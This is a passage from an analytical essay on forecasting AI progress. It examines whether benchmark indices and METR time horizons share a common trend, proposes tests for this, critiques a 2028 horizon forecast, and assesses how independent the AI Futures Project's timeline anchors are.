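Anthropic's staff surveys show a similar gap. The Indian Express reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while METR thinks capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a large gain in each person's output produces a smaller gain in overall progress. The survey figures may also be too high. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR said that an earlier staff survey gave little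 evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

The gap between coding and releases does not contradict the three claims about agreement, because those claims concern what models can do, and releases also depend on how organisations use the models. Even if capabilities follow a common curve, that curve could be a poor guide to how much finished software people will produce.

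## How can a common trend be tested and used in a forecast?

If the measures follow a common progress curve, an index built without coding benchmarks should speed up when the software measures do. A model ahead of trend on one measure should usually be ahead on the others. One shared breakpoint should predict later results about as well as a separate one for each measure, and the index should predict scores on tasks that no developer has trained for. Researchers could check most of this with existing data, but so far they have run only parts of the tests.

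### An index without coding

The data and code behind the original index are public, so an analyst could remove SWE-bench Verified, Aider Polyglot, GSO, Terminal-Bench and any METR results, refit the index, and compare it with the time horizon, a software series. Because the two use different units, the useful comparisons are the date of the breakpoint, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, and the number of index points per doubling of the time horizon in different years. It would be evidence against a common curve if the horizon sped up and the index without coding did not, or if the number of points per doubling steadily rose or fell.

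Epoch AI's software index can't replace the software series, because its slopes come from the general fit. The Cyber ECI has a similar problem, because Epoch AI builds it by adding 34 cyber-security benchmarks and fitting them jointly with the general ones.

The mathematics index in Epoch AI's comparison of curves comes closest to this test. It contains no coding benchmarks, Epoch fitted it separately, and its growth sped up with reasoning models, as the time horizon's did. Epoch rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This fixes the average pace between those two models, but an even rescaling cannot add or remove a breakpoint. The result supports a common curve, though only across two kinds of verifiable task. A stricter test would also exclude mathematics and rely on benchmarks such as story writing and video questions, on which fewer models have been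 tested.

Ho and colleagues estimated the trend 100 times, removing benchmarks at random each time. The median pace was 0.54 capability units a year, against 0.55 with all benchmarks, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend evidently doesn't depend on one or two benchmarks, but random removal would rarely take out all the coding benchmarks together.

They also took benchmarks from 2024 or later and compared those on which a major AI company had published a score with those on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress, but this difference could be due to chance. The result is mild evidence against heavy tuning to well-known benchmarks. It is little help in judging coding benchmarks specifically, because both groups included them, and it compares score levels rather than the pace of progress.

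### Models that run ahead of trend

An analyst can test whether two measures agree about individual models by fitting each measure's trend over time and subtracting it. The differences show how far each model was above or below the trend for its date. If the two measures' differences were unrelated, the measures would share little beyond an upward trend.

A small version of this test is possible with the seven models from GPT-4 to GPT-5 whose index scores and horizons appear above. After subtracting a straight line from each measure, the deviations correlate at about 0.74. Without GPT-4, the correlation falls to about 0.44. Both measures sped up, so the earliest and latest models lie above the straight line and the middle ones lie below it. This shared pattern creates a correlation even if individual models don't match. Subtracting a line with a bend would remove the pattern, but seven models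 are too few to estimate the bend well.

Noise also limits what the test can show. If half of the variation in each measure's deviations were noise, the correlation would average only 0.5 even if the true deviations matched perfectly. An analyst would need about 30 models to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero. METR's data cover only 26, and some of those are too old to have an ECI. The uncertainty estimates from Epoch's new Bayesian method would help an analyst judge how much noise to expect.

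Krakauer and Zhu each removed the effect of release date from sets of benchmarks and found that a good deal of correlation remained, but neither study included the time horizon. Epoch AI found that most generations of Claude models did better on software than their general index implied. This counts against the strictest form of a common curve, under which deviations should be random and not last for years at one company. Researchers could test a looser version by giving each developer a fixed offset and checking whether the remaining deviations coincide.

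### One breakpoint or two

This test compares two descriptions of the same data. In the shared version, the index and the horizon change pace on the same date and by the same factor:

index(t) = a₁ + b · g(t)

log₂ horizon(t) = a₂ + (b / k) · g(t)

g(t) = t + d · max(0, t − T)

Here T is the breakpoint, d is the proportional increase in slope after it, and k is the number of index points per doubling of the horizon. The separate version gives each measure its own T and d, so it has eight parameters instead of six. An analyst would compare how well the two versions predict later models, using the same expanding-window validation as Epoch. Dividing each measure's errors by its typical noise would stop one measure from dominating the comparison.

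If the separate version predicted consistently better, that would count against the common curve. Better predictions from the shared version would be weaker evidence in its favor, because extra parameters often hurt predictions when data are scarce. For example, Nguyen and Fithian re-analyzed METR's data and found that using one β for all models instead of METR's separate values gave better predictions on 11 of 12 criteria, but this does not prove that the true values are equal.

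The test is harder to pass if the analyst estimates k from early models only and keeps it fixed, because a k fitted to the whole period makes the average rates of progress agree automatically.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted its eight curves to each measure separately, which shows the best shape for each measure but not whether one set of parameters fits them all. A straight line fitted WeirdML V2 best, which suggests that a breakpoint shared by all four measures would fit it worse, unless the early record is too short to show a change. Epoch already has the data and the validation procedure, so adding a joint fit should be fairly easy. The main obstacle is that METR's older task suite measures horizons reliably only up to about 16 hours, which limits the later data that would be most useful.

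### Tasks that nobody has trained for

For each benchmark, Epoch AI publishes a curve that shows the expected score at any given ECI. Epoch fitted these curves to results it already had, so a real test would require predicting new scores before seeing them.

A research group would write tasks unlike the ones AI developers usually train on, and keep them private. Experts would grade any answers that a program couldn't. The group would run older models on the tasks to estimate the tasks' difficulty and slope. When a new model came out, the group would use its ECI from other benchmarks to predict its score, and publish the prediction before testing the model.

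Suppose the older results give a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ECI of 160 should score 50%, and one with an ECI of 170 should score 73%. If the second model scores only 55%, it performs like a model with an ECI of 162, so only 2 of the 10 points carried over to the new tasks. Similar shortfalls over several generations would be evidence against a common cause and for the view that developers improve separate abilities one by one. If nearly all the gain carried over, a forecaster would have much better grounds for applying the index to untested work.

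Nobody appears to have run the full test. Epoch AI could run a partial version with little effort, because it often adds benchmarks. In July 2026 it reported adding nine in one month and 13 more soon after, seven of which also feed into the index. If Epoch published predicted scores before each addition, it would build a record of how accurate its predictions were, although developers may already train for many of these tasks.

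### The forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues used their index to forecast. Frontier models had gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend for three years gave about 4.4 units in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They converted this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The paper does not define a week, but its conversion formula reproduces the published numbers only if a week has 168 hours. That is a calendar week, which is much longer than a working week.

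| Capability in October 2028 | Basis | Horizon in hours | Weeks of 168 hours | Weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Trend with data from before 2023 | 210 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 4.0 | Lower end of the pace interval | 440 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 4.4 | Main forecast | 1,920 | 11 | 48 |
| 4.5 | Figure in the appendix | 2,780 | 17 | 70 |
| 4.66 | Upper end of the pace interval | 5,020 | 30 | 125 |

METR's horizons measure working time, so 17 weeks of 168 hours is about 70 ordinary working weeks. A reader who took the forecast to mean four months of a person's work would underestimate it by a factor of four. The 17 weeks also corresponds to 4.5 units rather than 4.4, for which the formula gives about 11 weeks.

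The published interval is too narrow. Adding three years of growth to GPT-5's score reproduces the interval's lower end at 0.45 units a year and its upper end at 0.67. The interval therefore covers uncertainty about the past pace, but not about the conversion from scores to horizons or a change of trend. Ho and colleagues also fitted a line to a longer dataset that included models from before 2023. That line rose by only 0.42 units a year and reached 3.8 in 2028, which converts to a horizon below the published interval.

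Small errors in the index become large errors in hours. An error of 0.2 units multiplies the predicted horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.2), or 2.1. The top ten models in the paper span about 0.2 units, so starting from the tenth-best model instead of the best would roughly halve the forecast.

An error in the conversion rate has a larger effect on predictions further from the middle of the data. If the true coefficient were 10% below 3.69 and the line still passed through the middle of the data, at about 2.2 units, the horizon predicted at 4.4 units would fall by more than half. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that the true coefficient could well be lower, because many of the horizons used to fit the line were between 2 and 30 minutes, and a small gain in capability adds more doublings in that range than at longer horizons.

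Ho and colleagues also backtested their method. A line fitted to the data available at the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated the frontier over the following year. They had deliberately chosen a difficult date, just before the first reasoning models, and every later model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. A line fitted to the longer dataset would have missed by more. This is only one test, but it shows how a straight line fails when developers change how they train models. A small error on the index can still double the predicted horizon.

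The 2028 forecast has also been too low so far. Growth of 0.55 units a year from GPT-5's 150 points would have brought the ECI to about 166 by November 2026, but Globaia's chart puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. By the formula, that 8-point gap makes the horizon more than three times as long. Epoch's change of method may account for some of the gap.

### Pooling measures that overlap

A forecaster can average two overlapping measures. If both have a standard error of s and their errors correlate at ρ, the formula for the effective number of measures implies that

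standard error of the average = s · √((1 + ρ) / 2)

The ECI's pace since September 2024 implies 2.8 doublings of the horizon a year, and METR's own trend since 2024 implies 4.1. The average is about 3.45 doublings a year, or 120-fold growth in two years. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.6 doublings a year and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for two-year growth extends by a factor of 3.2 above and below that figure. The factor rises to 4.1 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 5.1 if they are identical.

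An error that affects both estimates equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, so a small gap between them doesn't show that the shared error is small. The forecaster should therefore try several values of ρ.

A forecast for a particular field needs its own terms as well:

log₂ horizon in field d = common trend + u_d + v_d · t

Here u_d is the field's head start or lag, in doublings, and v_d is how much faster or slower it moves each year. *Think Fast* (2026) gives a rough size for u_d. It estimated time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. When it fitted one benchmark at a time, the horizons mostly fell within about a factor of ten of the model's pooled horizon. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, or more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. The spread could be larger across all tasks, because the analysis left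 out unstable fits.

If a factor of ten covers about 95% of fields, u_d has a standard deviation of about 1.7 doublings. If v_d has a standard deviation of half a doubling a year, the two terms together would widen a three-year forecast by a factor of about 22 in each direction. Testing current models on the field's tasks would remove most of the uncertainty about u_d, but estimating v_d requires repeated tests over several years.

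Even a wide interval around a single trend doesn't account for the possibility that the trends separate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, models will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of hours or days on the same tasks. Horizons on easily verified software tasks could then rise sharply while performance on work that is hard to check improves much more slowly.

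A forecast is better if it gives the possibility of separate trends its own probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a common curve a 70% chance and separate trends 30%. Suppose also that a 16-fold gain on hard-to-check work within two years has a 95% probability under a common curve and 5% under separate trends. The combined probability is 68%, well below the 95% from the common curve alone. The 70% is a judgement, which the forecaster could revise using results from the four tests.

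### How independent are the AI Futures anchors?

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI companies will reach what it calls Automated Coder, the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) based this forecast on METR's time horizon. New horizon data and revised parameters moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group disliked relying so heavily on the horizon because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

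Its mid-2026 update added two more anchors. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simplest version, AI Futures Project assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for Automated Coder. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The other anchor is the annualised revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points.

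All three anchors gave similar dates. Kokotajlo wrote that they had reached "basically the same answer, independently" and became slightly more confident. The group had not picked the new anchors because their dates agreed. Uplift and revenue already appear as possible alternatives to METR's trend in the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The data also come from different sources, since METR tests models, companies survey their staff, and revenue comes from customers' payments.

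The steps that turn the data into a forecast date overlap much more. The revenue anchor is a function of the ECI or of effective compute, which the group's model treats as equivalent. Effective compute combines training computation with better algorithms. For the uplift trend, the group started from Anthropic staff surveys in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above the trend on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. An error in that ECI trend would therefore also affect the uplift anchor.

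The anchors also share the model's forecast of future growth. Each sets a level of capability for Automated Coder, and the model uses the same projection to estimate when AI will reach it. Suppose the three levels were 25, 30 and 35 ECI points away. At 15 points a year, AI would reach them in 20, 24 and 28 months. If progress slowed to 10 points a year, it would take 30, 36 and 42 months. Each wait would be 50% longer than forecast, even though the three forecasts agreed fairly well.

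The same people also chose the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but one of them, Eli Lifland, saw the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift values. They say they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The formal model handles the overlap reasonably well. It forecasts with each anchor separately, then takes a weighted mixture of the three distributions. A mixture has at least as much variance as its components do on average, so the model doesn't count agreement between the anchors as extra precision. Kokotajlo's added confidence is a separate judgement, and given the overlap, only a small increase is justified. Another of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, instead lowered the model's 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly because of factors the model might have missed.

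A measure of uplift that used neither staff surveys nor the ECI would be a more independent anchor. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository and had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken without AI. By these estimates, 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026 produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. Two measurements a year apart are too few to establish a trend, but if Epoch repeated the study every quarter, forecasters could compare its rate of change with that of the other anchors.
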